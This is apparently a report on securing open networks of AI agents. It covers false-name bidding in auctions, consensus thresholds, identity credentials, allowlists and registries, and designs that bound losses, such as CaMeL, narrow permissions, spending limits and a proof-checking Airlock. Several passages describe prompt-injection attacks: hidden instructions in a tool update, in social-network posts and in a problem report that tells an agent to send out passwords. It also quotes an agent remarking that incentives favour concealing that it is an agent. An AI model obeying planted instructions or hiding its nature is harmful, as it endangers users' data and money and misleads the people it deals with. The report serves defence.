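Markets have the same weakness, because prices depend on how many bidders compete. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction allocates goods to maximize their total value to the bidders, and charges each winner for the loss that its presence causes the others. If every bidder uses only one name, no bidder can do better than by bidding honestly.

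Suppose a purchasing agent bids for two items worth 7 and 5 to it, and a rival bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. If the agent bids under one name, it wins both items because its total of 12 is more than 10. It pays 10, the value the rival loses by not winning the pair.

Now the agent bids 7 for one item under one name and 5 for the other under a second name.

| Name | Value to the others without this name | Value to the others with it | Payment |
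|---|---|---|---|
| Bids 7 | 10 (the rival wins) | 5 | 5 |
| Bids 5 | 10 (the rival wins) | 7 | 3 |

The agent gets the same items for 8 instead of 10. The auction counts each name as a benefit to the other, so it gives both a discount. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a similar example where a second name lowers the payment from 12 to 10.

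Under the payment rule, an agent using two names can get both items for free, not just at a discount. If each name bids 10 for its item, the others get 10 whether or not that name takes part, so each name pays nothing. An agent that values the items at only 1 each could therefore take both from a rival who would have paid up to 10. The seller's list includes everyone but has one entry too many, which breaks Reiter's third assumption, that different names belong to different individuals.

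Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can both resist false names and always give the goods to those who value them most. The VCG auction resists false names if a newcomer never adds more value to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller one. Identical items meet this condition if each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The example fails it because the rival wants only the pair, so the two names are worth more together than apart. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an earlier design that resists false names in general but sometimes gives the goods to the wrong bidder. A seller who can't count bidders therefore has to restrict what it sells or accept that it will sometimes misallocate the goods.

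### Counting a costly resource

Bitcoin showed that strangers can agree on a shared record without a list of members. It gives each participant influence in proportion to its computing power, so running one machine under a thousand names gains nothing. Many later systems instead use stake, which is currency that a participant locks up as a deposit. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the attacker holding less than some fraction of the resource, rather than on how many participants the attacker controls.

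Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that the guarantee also depends on how much the system knows about who is currently taking part.

| What the system knows | Example | Attacker's share must be below, if messages arrive within a known time | Attacker's share must be below, if the network may stall for an unknown time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about current participants | Bitcoin | 1/2 | No guarantee |
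| A list of holders, some of whom may be offline | Ouroboros | 1/2 | No guarantee |
| A list of holders, with all honest ones online | Algorand | 1/2 | 1/3 |

"No guarantee" applies even if nobody cheats, because a participant that stops hearing from half of the others can't tell whether they have left or their messages are late. The remaining half has to carry on in case the others have left, but if the messages are only late, both halves carry on and produce conflicting records. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which people start and stop all the time. In Bitcoin's setting, the guarantee also holds only with high probability, because no procedure without randomness can be sure to finish if there is any attacker.

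A system that counts resources needs an economic argument as well. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) distinguish how much of the resource an attacker can hold without breaking the system from how likely someone is to acquire more and use it. The tolerable share can be proved mathematically, but the likelihood depends on what an attack costs. A stake system can raise this cost by confiscating the attacker's deposit. Budish and colleagues prove that this can be done without harming honest participants if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake, honest holders stay online and messages arrive within a known time. If the network may stall, an attacker with a third of the stake can sell it before anyone notices the attack.

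When attackers exceed the limit, a guarantee can weaken in steps instead of failing completely. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) presents a recovery procedure for groups that normally tolerate just under a third of their members being dishonest. When the record splits, the honest members use the conflicting votes as evidence to expel those who cast them, and they cancel the most recent entries. An attacker who controls less than five ninths of the members can split the record at most once, and one who controls less than two thirds can split it at most twice.

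The recovery requires messages to get through within some known time around the attack, though that time can be long. The model also has a fixed set of members, so it doesn't cover culprits who come back under new names. Cancelling an entry helps only if the action is reversible, so a group of agents can restore a ledger balance but not recall a passport sent to the wrong address.

### One person, one credential

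Computing power and money are poor measures of how many people are behind a group of agents. A proof of personhood is a credential that a person can get only once, for example after an in-person check or an eye scan. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described a version that lets the holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

If each vote on the shared ledger required such a credential, the attacker with four agents would have one vote. The group would then have eight members and one fault, which is within its limit. The attacker could still pay other people to use their credentials. If renting one costs 50 euros, breaking a group with seven honest members takes four credentials and costs 200 euros. Breaking one with 10,000 honest members takes 5,000 credentials and costs 250,000 euros. Proof of personhood therefore protects large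 groups but does very little for small ones. It also requires some coordination among issuers, because a person who can get a credential from each of four issuers has four votes.

Another proposal is to bind each agent to a person or company that answers for it. The group could then count all agents with the same owner as one member. This matters when agents far outnumber their owners, as they did on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An owner who can be sued also has a reason to supervise the agent. But binding doesn't stop one person from setting up several companies, so it works best together with a limit on identities. It also doesn't prevent harm by an owner who can't be found or can't pay.

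The infrastructure for either approach is incomplete. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that agents in open networks have no common identity provider, and suggest digital credentials that several organisations could check. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards, which their safety measures depend on, as a gap. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that cryptocurrencies let anyone open an account and transfer money without registering. They present this as an advantage for payments by agents, because conventional finance expects every account to have a human owner, but it is a drawback for an operator trying to count owners.

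### Members that run the same model

Even if every member has a separate owner, many of them may run the same language model and make the same mistakes. The one-third limit still holds, because its proofs already allow the faulty members to coordinate perfectly, which covers members that fail together by accident as well as by design. But shared mistakes change the chance that the number of faulty members exceeds the limit.

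A group of ten agents tolerates three faults. If each agent fails on 5% of decisions, independently of the others, four or more fail together on about 0.1% of decisions. If all ten run the same model and fail on the same 5%, the group exceeds its limit on 5% of decisions, about fifty times as often. Adding members solves the problem only if the failures are independent, since a hundred copies of the same model would still fail together on 5% of decisions. A single web page with hidden instructions could cause such a failure in every copy that reads it.

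The obvious remedy is to use different models. The group can survive the failure of any one model only if no more than f members use the same one, which takes at least four models. Ten agents could be split 3, 3, 3 and 1. The operator needs to know which model each member uses, but other companies may not say or may switch models without notice.

Different models may also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is a reason not to treat four suppliers as four independent members, although errors on test questions are not the same as unsafe actions.

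Agreement also doesn't make a decision right. Lamport and colleagues point out that their procedure can only make all working machines use the same input, which may itself be meaningless. If ten copies of a model all misread a fraudulent invoice as genuine, the procedure will work as intended and they will agree to pay it.

Finally, the theory assumes that honest members follow the procedure whatever the others tell them. Ordinary software does this, but a language model may change its vote because another member argues well, as in the group debate that Reid and colleagues describe. An attacker with a single identity in a group of ten could exceed the limit by persuading three honest members. The operator can prevent some of this by having ordinary software count the votes and collecting each agent's vote before it sees the others' arguments.

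## Approved-agent lists and registries as AI agents spread

A group of agents that votes on payments has to decide which agents may join, and a company has to decide whether its agent should deal with each outside agent that contacts it. Both usually keep an allowlist, a list of approved agents or tools, and refuse everything else.

An allowlist applies Reiter's closed-world rule more safely than an inventory does. An operator who assumes that an inventory lists every agent may be wrong, whereas software that enforces an allowlist refuses any agent missing from it, even one nobody has heard of. Leaving an honest agent off an allowlist loses the company an order, but leaving an agent out of an inventory can invalidate a safety argument. However, an allowlist stops agents only where software checks it.

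### Checking one order

Suppose a furniture wholesaler has a sales agent that takes orders from customers' agents. One of these agents orders 40 chairs on credit, for delivery to a new address. Before the sales agent sees the order, ordinary software takes five steps:

1. It checks the order's digital signature against the key on file for that customer's agent.
2. It reads the agent's description of itself, often called an agent card, which lists what the agent can do and how to reach it.
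3. It looks the agent up in a registry, a directory that records who registered the agent and whether the registration is current.
4. It applies the wholesaler's own rules, such as whether this agent may buy on credit.
5. It checks that nobody has revoked the agent's approval.

The signature matters because anyone can copy a name. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant share of requests sent under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers came from somewhere else. Websites whose allowlists checked only the name let these requests in.

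An agent card has a similar weakness, because the agent's owner writes it. In *OpenAgenet*, a technical report on agent infrastructure, Xu (2026) points out that a description doesn't establish who controls an agent, what it is authorized to do or whether it is fit to call.

Revocation works only if the update arrives in time. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Similarly, if the wholesaler's software updates its allowlist once a day, a revoked agent can keep ordering for up to a day.

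If the order passes every check, the wholesaler knows that someone holding an approved agent's key sent it, but not which other agents influenced it.

### Four ways past the list

An unlisted agent can look like a human customer. The wholesaler also has a website for people, where a customer's AI browser can log in with the customer's password and order the same 40 chairs. No allowlist applies there, because the software registers only a login from a familiar account. HUMAN Security found that 77% of agents' activity on websites in 2025 was on product and search pages, but 8.8% was on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% at checkout.

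An approved agent can also delegate. The customer's agent might ask a specialist agent to choose the chairs and supply the delivery address, then sign the result. The wholesaler could require a signature from every agent that handled the order. That would expose open delegation, but it would miss an agent that asks another for advice and repeats it as its own, because the second agent would not sign.

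A shared tool gives an unlisted agent a route into the wholesaler's system. Suppose the sales agent uses a public tool to calculate delivery costs. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could add a routine-looking update to such a tool. The tool would still return correct figures but would now include hidden instructions. If publishers sign their releases, the sales agent can check who published the update, but it can't tell from the signature whether the code is safe or whether another AI agent wrote it.

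Finally, an unlisted agent can write something that an approved agent later reads, such as a product review. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook also let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become dangerous after someone had checked it.

One remedy for this last problem is taint tracing, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label through every later step. The wholesaler could then ask a person to confirm any address that came from an unlisted source. But if an agent summarises ten documents, the summary must carry all ten labels. Before long, nearly everything the agent produces may carry a label from an unlisted source, leaving people with too much to check.

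### Three tiers of deployment

How much an operator can do about these routes depends on what rules the other agents follow. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sets common rules | Why agents' owners trust each other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | They know where every agent came from | A company's internal help-desk agents |
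| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that they all use | The shared framework vouches for members | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environments | Nobody | They have verified each other, or they don't trust each other | A service agent that answers anyone |

The tier depends on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance. A company that runs 50 of its own agents and connects to one stranger's agent therefore has to plan for an open environment, at least wherever the stranger's agent has influence.

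Reid and colleagues warn that companies may put systems built for human customers in the wrong tier. If the wholesaler's website has one AI assistant and serves only people, every agent belongs to the wholesaler, so singular governance seems to fit. Once a customer sends an agent to talk to the assistant, the system contains an agent that the wholesaler doesn't govern. The deployment is now federated if the customer has logged in, accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them. Otherwise, it is in an open environment. The wholesaler may not notice the change, because nothing on its side is different.

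The mistake matters because a safeguard designed for people may fail against software. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants a refund for one in a thousand ways of wording a request. A person who tries five wordings has about a 0.5% chance of getting a refund, while an agent that tries 2,000 has about an 86% chance.

The operator also loses some of its ability to recover from errors. Under singular governance, it can inspect every agent's records and undo an error throughout the system, but under federated governance it needs other organisations' cooperation, or a dispute procedure, to reverse a deal. For open environments, Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

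A company's own agent can also move the company into a different tier. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and receive messages from an attacker's bot through it. An agent that can open connections can therefore add counterparties that its operator never approved.

### How quickly a list becomes incomplete

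An allowlist at a single entrance doesn't need to include every agent to be safe. A complete list matters when the operator needs to know every agent that can influence a result, for instance to justify a claim of singular governance. The following figures are newly calculated, not measured.

Suppose the operator misses each relevant agent with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that a list of n agents is complete is then

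(1 − m)<sup>n</sup>.

| Agents that should be on the list | Chance that the list is complete if m = 1% | Average number missing | Largest m that keeps the chance at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 0.01% |

Even an operator that identifies 99% of agents will almost certainly miss some if there are 1,000. Delegation quickly increases the number of agents to list. If ten counterparties each rely on nine other agents, the list needs 100 entries instead of ten, and the chance that it is complete falls from 90% to 37%.

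Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the 1,000 agents are 50 copies each of 20 products, and that the operator either recognises a product or misses every copy of it. With a 1% chance of missing each product, the list is complete 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). But when it is incomplete, at least 50 agents are missing, and they probably all behave the same way.

A complete list also goes out of date. Suppose 100 counterparties each start a new agent once a year on average, at random times, and the operator learns of each one after 30 days. At any moment, about eight agents are running that the operator doesn't know about (100 × 30/365), and the chance that the operator knows about every agent is about 0.03%. That chance rises to at least 76% if the operator learns of each new agent within a day, but this depends on the counterparties reporting promptly.

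### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on how many agents go unlisted is patchy, and much of it comes from companies that sell ways to find them. Still, it is enough to show that operators can't assume every agent is listed.

Most companies that Reid and colleagues consulted weren't yet deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their business. But consumers' agents had begun using services that companies had built for people. Unlisted agents can therefore spread without companies choosing to work with them.

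Headlines about web traffic exaggerate how common such agents are. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (June 2026) reported that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. In March, Prince had expected bots to stay below half until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The 57.5% includes bots of every kind. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) calls the shift a milestone for "agent traffic", but also reports that 52% of crawler requests were collecting data for AI training.

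Agents that use websites on someone's behalf are much rarer. HUMAN Security found that they made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, although their traffic had grown 7,851% in a year from a very low base. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) covers 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days. About 0.2% of them were agents browsing for a person, and the share rose to roughly one in 300 when other bots were excluded. The true share may be higher, since a detector can mistake a well-disguised agent for a person.

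Even a rate of one in 300 is enough to undermine the assumption that every customer is human. If that rate applied to the wholesaler's website, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one agent among its first 200 apparently human visitors, and about a 96% chance among its first 1,000. The rate varies by industry, though, and agent traffic is concentrated in retail, media and travel.

Registration doesn't necessarily reveal who is behind an agent. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. The number of accounts therefore didn't show how many separate parties there were. Sybil attacks exploit this weakness.

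*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools for agents, published on servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The share of new servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Over a similar period, tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. An operator who approves a tool's publisher may know nothing about the agent that wrote the code, although an AI-written tool is not itself an unlisted agent and a person usually asked for it to be written.

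### Agents that their own organisations don't know about

Companies often don't have a complete list even of the agents on their own systems. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% said their organisation had found previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident even though their organisation had found agents it didn't know about.

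These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a company with good monitoring should find unknown agents. But only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so many old ones probably still have their passwords and permissions. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey is better evidence that companies often find unknown agents than of how many remain undiscovered.

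The Cloud Security Alliance survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. These organisations can't use their activity records to count their agents.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why unapproved agents are hard to find. An agent on an employee's laptop connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so does much ordinary software. For any agent, one can build a "behavioural twin" by connecting the same program to a non-AI service. In their tests, two detection rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 test agents in most runs.

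That detector still found an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, 12 hourly scans, or about half a day, would bring the chance of missing the agent below 1%. An agent that runs once for a few seconds and deletes itself would probably never be detected. The tests used a single computer, so they are better evidence of where detection fails than of how often it fails.

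Canale and Soulis also argue that the number of unapproved tools will grow exponentially if agents create new ones faster than the company retires old ones. This prediction comes from a model rather than measured data, but the rise in AI-written tools and the shortage of retirement procedures both make it more plausible.

People outside a company can also encounter an agent they had no reason to expect. Suppose a company tests an agent with internet access, and the agent submits malicious code to an outside open-source project. The project's maintainer could not have listed the agent in advance. An allowlist of known contributors might keep it out, but open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers.

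### Who admits agents, and who vouches for them

Registries are meant to give strangers a way to check each other. The proposals differ mainly in who decides which agents get in.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that borrows from the system that turns website names into network addresses. An organisation called the Root keeps a list of trusted registries, each of which registers agents under its own suffix. For example, someone who proves control of abc.com might register an agent as abc.com.atiagent.cn. Other agents then search for the abilities they need, and the search service removes expired, revoked and untrusted agents from the results.

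The design has three levels of authentication. The basic level checks the agent's certificates, the next compares them with a public log of registrations, and the highest also checks that the agent's key matches its domain's records. Each higher level gives stronger evidence of identity, but none tests how the agent behaves. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, so it could register all of Moltbook's agents in about 80 seconds, though finding out who owns them would take far longer.

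The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) divides the work among more organisations. A Registrar checks an applicant's evidence, but the Root makes the final decision and signs the accepted record. A committee can decide who may run the Registrars and the search services. Each search service may show only agents in its authorised fields, so one approved for manufacturing can't list medical agents even if it has their details.

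Without a central authority, owners can adopt voluntary standards for digital credentials. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. The comparison also suggests a limit, because a certificate shows only that a website controls its domain, so fraudulent websites can get one too.

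| Approach | Who admits agents | Who vouches for them | What happens to unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own allowlist | The company | The company | The company's software refuses them |
| Zhang and colleagues | A registry that the Root trusts | The registry, with certificates | They don't appear in search results |
| Xu | The Root, after a Registrar's check | The Root, with a signed record | They don't appear in search results |
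| Voluntary credentials | Nobody, since owners choose to take part | Any issuer that the other party trusts | Each counterparty decides how to treat them |

Leaving an agent out of a registry's search results makes it harder to find, but it can still find others. For example, an unregistered agent that already has a wholesaler's web address can go there directly. The registry protects the wholesaler only if the wholesaler's software also blocks unregistered agents everywhere they could connect, including the website meant for people.

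Having several registries creates another gap. Xu's technical report lists coordination between independent Roots as unfinished work. Until it is done, companies that use one Root may not recognize an agent registered with another. If the wholesaler solves this by accepting agents from every Root, its allowlist becomes only as strict as the most lenient Root.

Revocation is also harder with voluntary credentials, because no central service is in contact with everyone who might check one. Current systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly. Reid and colleagues note that this works poorly for long-running agents. If 10,000 agents each need a new credential every hour, the issuer must produce 240,000 a day, and an hour-long outage at the issuer could lock out all of them.

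Registration also has to be worthwhile for honest agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email from an AI agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had been told never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The agent reported that identity checks didn't block it once in 20 hours, because other barriers, such as puzzles meant to exclude bots, stopped it first. It wrote that websites refused it in the same way whether or not it declared itself, and concluded that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment".

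A registry could give such an agent a reason to disclose that it is an agent, but only if companies serve registered agents at least as well as they serve apparent humans. If the wholesaler makes registered agents wait for approval while anyone with a customer's password can order immediately, customers will tell their agents to use the password. The allowlist will then cover a shrinking share of the agents that deal with the wholesaler.

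### What the EU AI Act expects

Under European law, the provider of a high-risk AI system must consider other AI systems, including those it doesn't control, but it doesn't need a complete list of them. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assess the risks of the system's intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

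Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must also document, where applicable, how it interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. Article 72 requires monitoring after release to include, where relevant, an analysis of interactions with other AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Many ordinary sales and purchasing agents will not be classed as high-risk.

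A provider can meet a foreseeability standard through reasonable conduct even if its list of AI agents is incomplete. The provider of the applicant-ranking software, for example, should expect applicants to use AI agents that write applications and test which phrases rank well. It can plan for such agents without naming any of them. If an agent of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected corrupts the ranking, the provider may still have met its legal duty, but a safety proof that assumed no such agent existed would no longer apply.

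Companies' own procedures can be stricter than the law. Reid and colleagues observe that conventional risk assessment calls for a full list of a system's activities before deployment. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. A foreseeability standard lets a company go ahead with an incomplete list if it has considered the kinds of systems it should expect.

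Those kinds will multiply as evidence accumulates. A few years ago, a provider could reasonably have assumed that a person was filling in each job application, but that assumption would be hard to defend after the traffic measurements and surveys of 2026.

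## Designs that limit what any agent can do

An operator can't foresee every kind of agent, but it can limit what its own systems allow any agent to do. Its safety claim then changes from "the agents on this list won't cause the harm" to "whatever agents exist and whatever they do, the loss through this channel is at most L". To make this claim, the operator has to know its own channels but not which agents exist.

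Cryptographers had to make this change early, because attackers don't announce themselves.

### Protocols that are safe only alone

A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages that, for example, keeps outsiders from reading them. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol that shares keys with an existing one. The new protocol can be very strong by itself and still let the attacker break the existing one.

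In *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, Canetti gives a similar example with sealed bids. Each bidder publishes a commitment, a scrambled version of its bid that hides the amount and that the bidder can later open in only one way. Suppose an honest bidder commits to 500 euros. A rival announces that it uses its own protocol, in which a commitment to any number stands for a bid one euro higher. It then copies the honest bidder's commitment without knowing the amount. When the honest bidder opens the commitment, the rival uses the same opening, which makes its own bid 501 euros.

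The original protocol still hid the bid and prevented anyone from changing it. Its proof covered only the protocol running alone, and the rival may have invented the other protocol afterwards.

An operator's own protocols can also undermine each other. In another of Canetti's examples, two parties agree on a secret key under a protocol that lets anyone check whether a guess at the key is right. This is harmless by itself if the key is long, because nobody will guess it. It becomes harmful if the parties then use the key to encrypt a message that is either "buy" or "sell". In a simplified version with single digits, the key is 7, "buy" is 1, "sell" is 2, and the sender adds the key to the message. An outsider who sees 8 subtracts 1 and asks whether the key is 7. The answer "yes" reveals both the key and the message.

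### Security in every environment

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security so that it covers every possible environment. This avoids testing a protocol beside every other known protocol, which would require a list that any attacker can make incomplete.

The definition of security compares the real protocol with an ideal process, in which everyone gives their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party that computes and returns the results. For sealed bids, this party would keep the bids in a safe until the deadline. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to the ideal process.

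To make this precise, Canetti adds an environment, a program that stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their attackers and human users. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. It then guesses whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal process. The protocol is universally composable if, for every attacker A on the real protocol, there is an attacker S on the ideal process such that, for every environment E,

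|P(E guesses "real" with the protocol and A) − P(E guesses "real" with the ideal process and S)|

is negligibly small. The definition considers only attackers and environments with realistic computing power.

The guarantee covers protocols that nobody has listed. If some unknown protocol could break the real one, an environment could run that protocol, detect the damage and guess "real". By definition, no environment can do this reliably. The guarantee also weakens only in proportion to the number of copies. If one copy differs from the ideal process by at most ε, then m copies differ from m ideal processes by at most mε. With ε = 10<sup>−20</sup>, the difference for a million copies is at most 10<sup>−14</sup>.

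Some tasks can't meet such a strict definition without a set-up that the parties trust, typically a random string that everyone can read and nobody chose. In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin found that no two-party commitment protocol is universally composable without a trusted set-up. Canetti's tutorial explains that, with suitable set-up, protocols can resist most attacks by specially designed rivals.

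The set-up partly restores the need for a list. Canetti's 2001 framework assumes that such a string belongs to a single run of the protocol. In 2007, Canetti and three colleagues showed that the string is no longer enough for commitments if other protocols may use it too. The operator then has to know who else uses the set-up, or choose a stronger set-up.

The guarantee also does not fix flaws in the ideal process. In the auction where an agent bids under two names to get a discount, even a perfectly trustworthy auctioneer would give the discount, and so would a universally composable protocol that replaces the auctioneer.

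### Separating instructions from data

Nobody can write a complete ideal process for an assistant that handles whatever its user asks. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, compares an agent to a partly trusted human delegate. An employer expects such a delegate to fail sometimes, so the employer limits the delegate's authority and prepares to recover from failures.

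In one example, a developer asks an agent to summarise problem reports about a software project and update its documentation. One report contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud passwords to a stranger and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's own permissions, so the computer treats each step as ordinary work. The attack works the same way whether the stranger is a person or an AI agent that nobody has heard of.

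CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents this by separating instructions from data. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts only the values the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. An instruction hidden in a problem report can therefore spoil the summary but can't add a step that sends passwords.

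On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Tasks such as "do whatever this email asks" are especially hard for CaMeL because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read.

False data can still cause harm without changing the plan. If a supplier's quote gives an inflated price, the second model correctly extracts it and the software pays it. Other designs also control tool calls in code. As Ciliberto and colleagues describe them, FIDES and RTBAS restrict where information may flow, and FORGE applies formal rules to the history of an agent's actions. These systems can guarantee that an agent follows a policy, but whoever wrote the policy still has to show that following it is safe.

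### Narrow permissions

The developer's agent needed to read problem reports and edit one folder of documentation. With only those permissions, it could not have opened the password file, deleted the project's history or connected to a stranger's server, whatever instructions the report contained.

Progent, another 2025 system, enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. In an early evaluation on AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from about 41% to about 2%, and the agent remained about as useful. A benchmark suits this approach because its designers know which permissions each task needs. In ordinary use, though, people request things nobody planned for, and an agent with too few permissions has to stop and ask.

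Permissions also tend to accumulate, and an attacker may be able to exploit one left over from an earlier task. Chen and colleagues find that research is fairly mature on attacks and benchmarks but weak on removing permissions after an agent has received them. Of the 50 papers they review, 11 are about attacks and only two are about day-to-day operation.

### Spending limits and circuit breakers

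The operator can limit some permissions by quantity, though others are dangerous in any amount. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend at most $200 per order and $1,000 per day, and software outside the agent enforces both limits, counting fees and unpaid orders. The agent can then lose at most $1,000 a day through that channel, however many dishonest sellers it meets and whether or not they cooperate. Unlike infra-Bayesian methods, which assume a limit on what outsiders will do, this design enforces a limit on what the agent can spend.

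If the $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after, so the software should apply the limit to any 24-hour period. Even then, the fraud could cost $365,000 a year if nobody notices it.

The $200 limit doesn't change the daily maximum, but it forces a thief to make at least five orders. Suppose a check after each fraudulent order has a 30% chance of catching it and stopping the agent, independently of the other checks. The average loss on the first day is then

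200 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) ≈ $555,

while a single order for $1,000 would take everything at once.

A circuit breaker stops the agent when something looks wrong. For example, it might stop all purchases once the agent has spent $3,000 that no person has reviewed. This limits the loss between reviews to $3,000, however many days pass. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too fast.

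A limit works only if the software that acts has to obey it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that was not connected to the software sending the orders.

Designers can calculate the security of a spending limit without measuring it on a benchmark. The number of tasks the limit keeps an agent from completing depends on the business. If 12 of a company's 100 monthly orders exceed a $200 limit, a person has to handle those 12. Circuit breakers add false alarms. If ordinary variation trips a breaker on 1% of days, it stops automatic purchasing about four times a year. A hostile agent could also interrupt a competitor's business by placing suspicious offers that trip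 the breaker.

The spending limit covers only the operator's money. If the agent spends $150 on a stranger's private medical records, the harm to that person may be far greater than $150.

### Failing closed

Every limit needs a rule for what happens when the software can't check it. A system that fails closed refuses the action or stops. If the service that records spending is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a purchasing system that fails closed refuses about one order in 200. A system that fails open accepts those orders unchecked, so any attacker who can disable the service can remove the limit.

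Stopping isn't always safe, though. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's files could leave them split between two computers, so the designer has to choose a safe way to stop, such as restoring the original files.

Failing closed also works only where the software is built to require a check. Payment software that needs an answer from the spending service detects when none arrives and blocks the payment. But if an agent pays by a route that nobody connected to the spending service, no software is waiting for an answer, so the payment goes through unchecked.

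### Proof-carrying contracts

The ledger proof for the 2,000-euro budget is part of a larger scheme by Ciliberto and colleagues, which lets the parties to a contract enforce almost any condition they can state precisely. A program called the Airlock holds the money, documents and passwords, and the agent can act only by sending it requests. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the tool's description covers the request and that the contract will still hold afterwards. The agent can't always see the full state, so the contract must hold in every state the tool could reach from any starting state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. The Airlock checks the proof before it acts.

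For example, an agent that has committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget might request a hotel booking that can cost at most 1,000. The total can't exceed 1,900, so the proof is simple arithmetic. But if the budget also covers a deposit of between 0 and 150 euros that the agent can't see, the total could reach 2,050. No valid proof exists in that case, so the Airlock rejects the booking even if the deposit is zero.

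The Airlock can block an agent's requests without detecting bad intentions. In an example session, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, a planted message tells the agent to send a family's passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks both requests because the hotel has no qualifying rating and the address is not an approved recipient.

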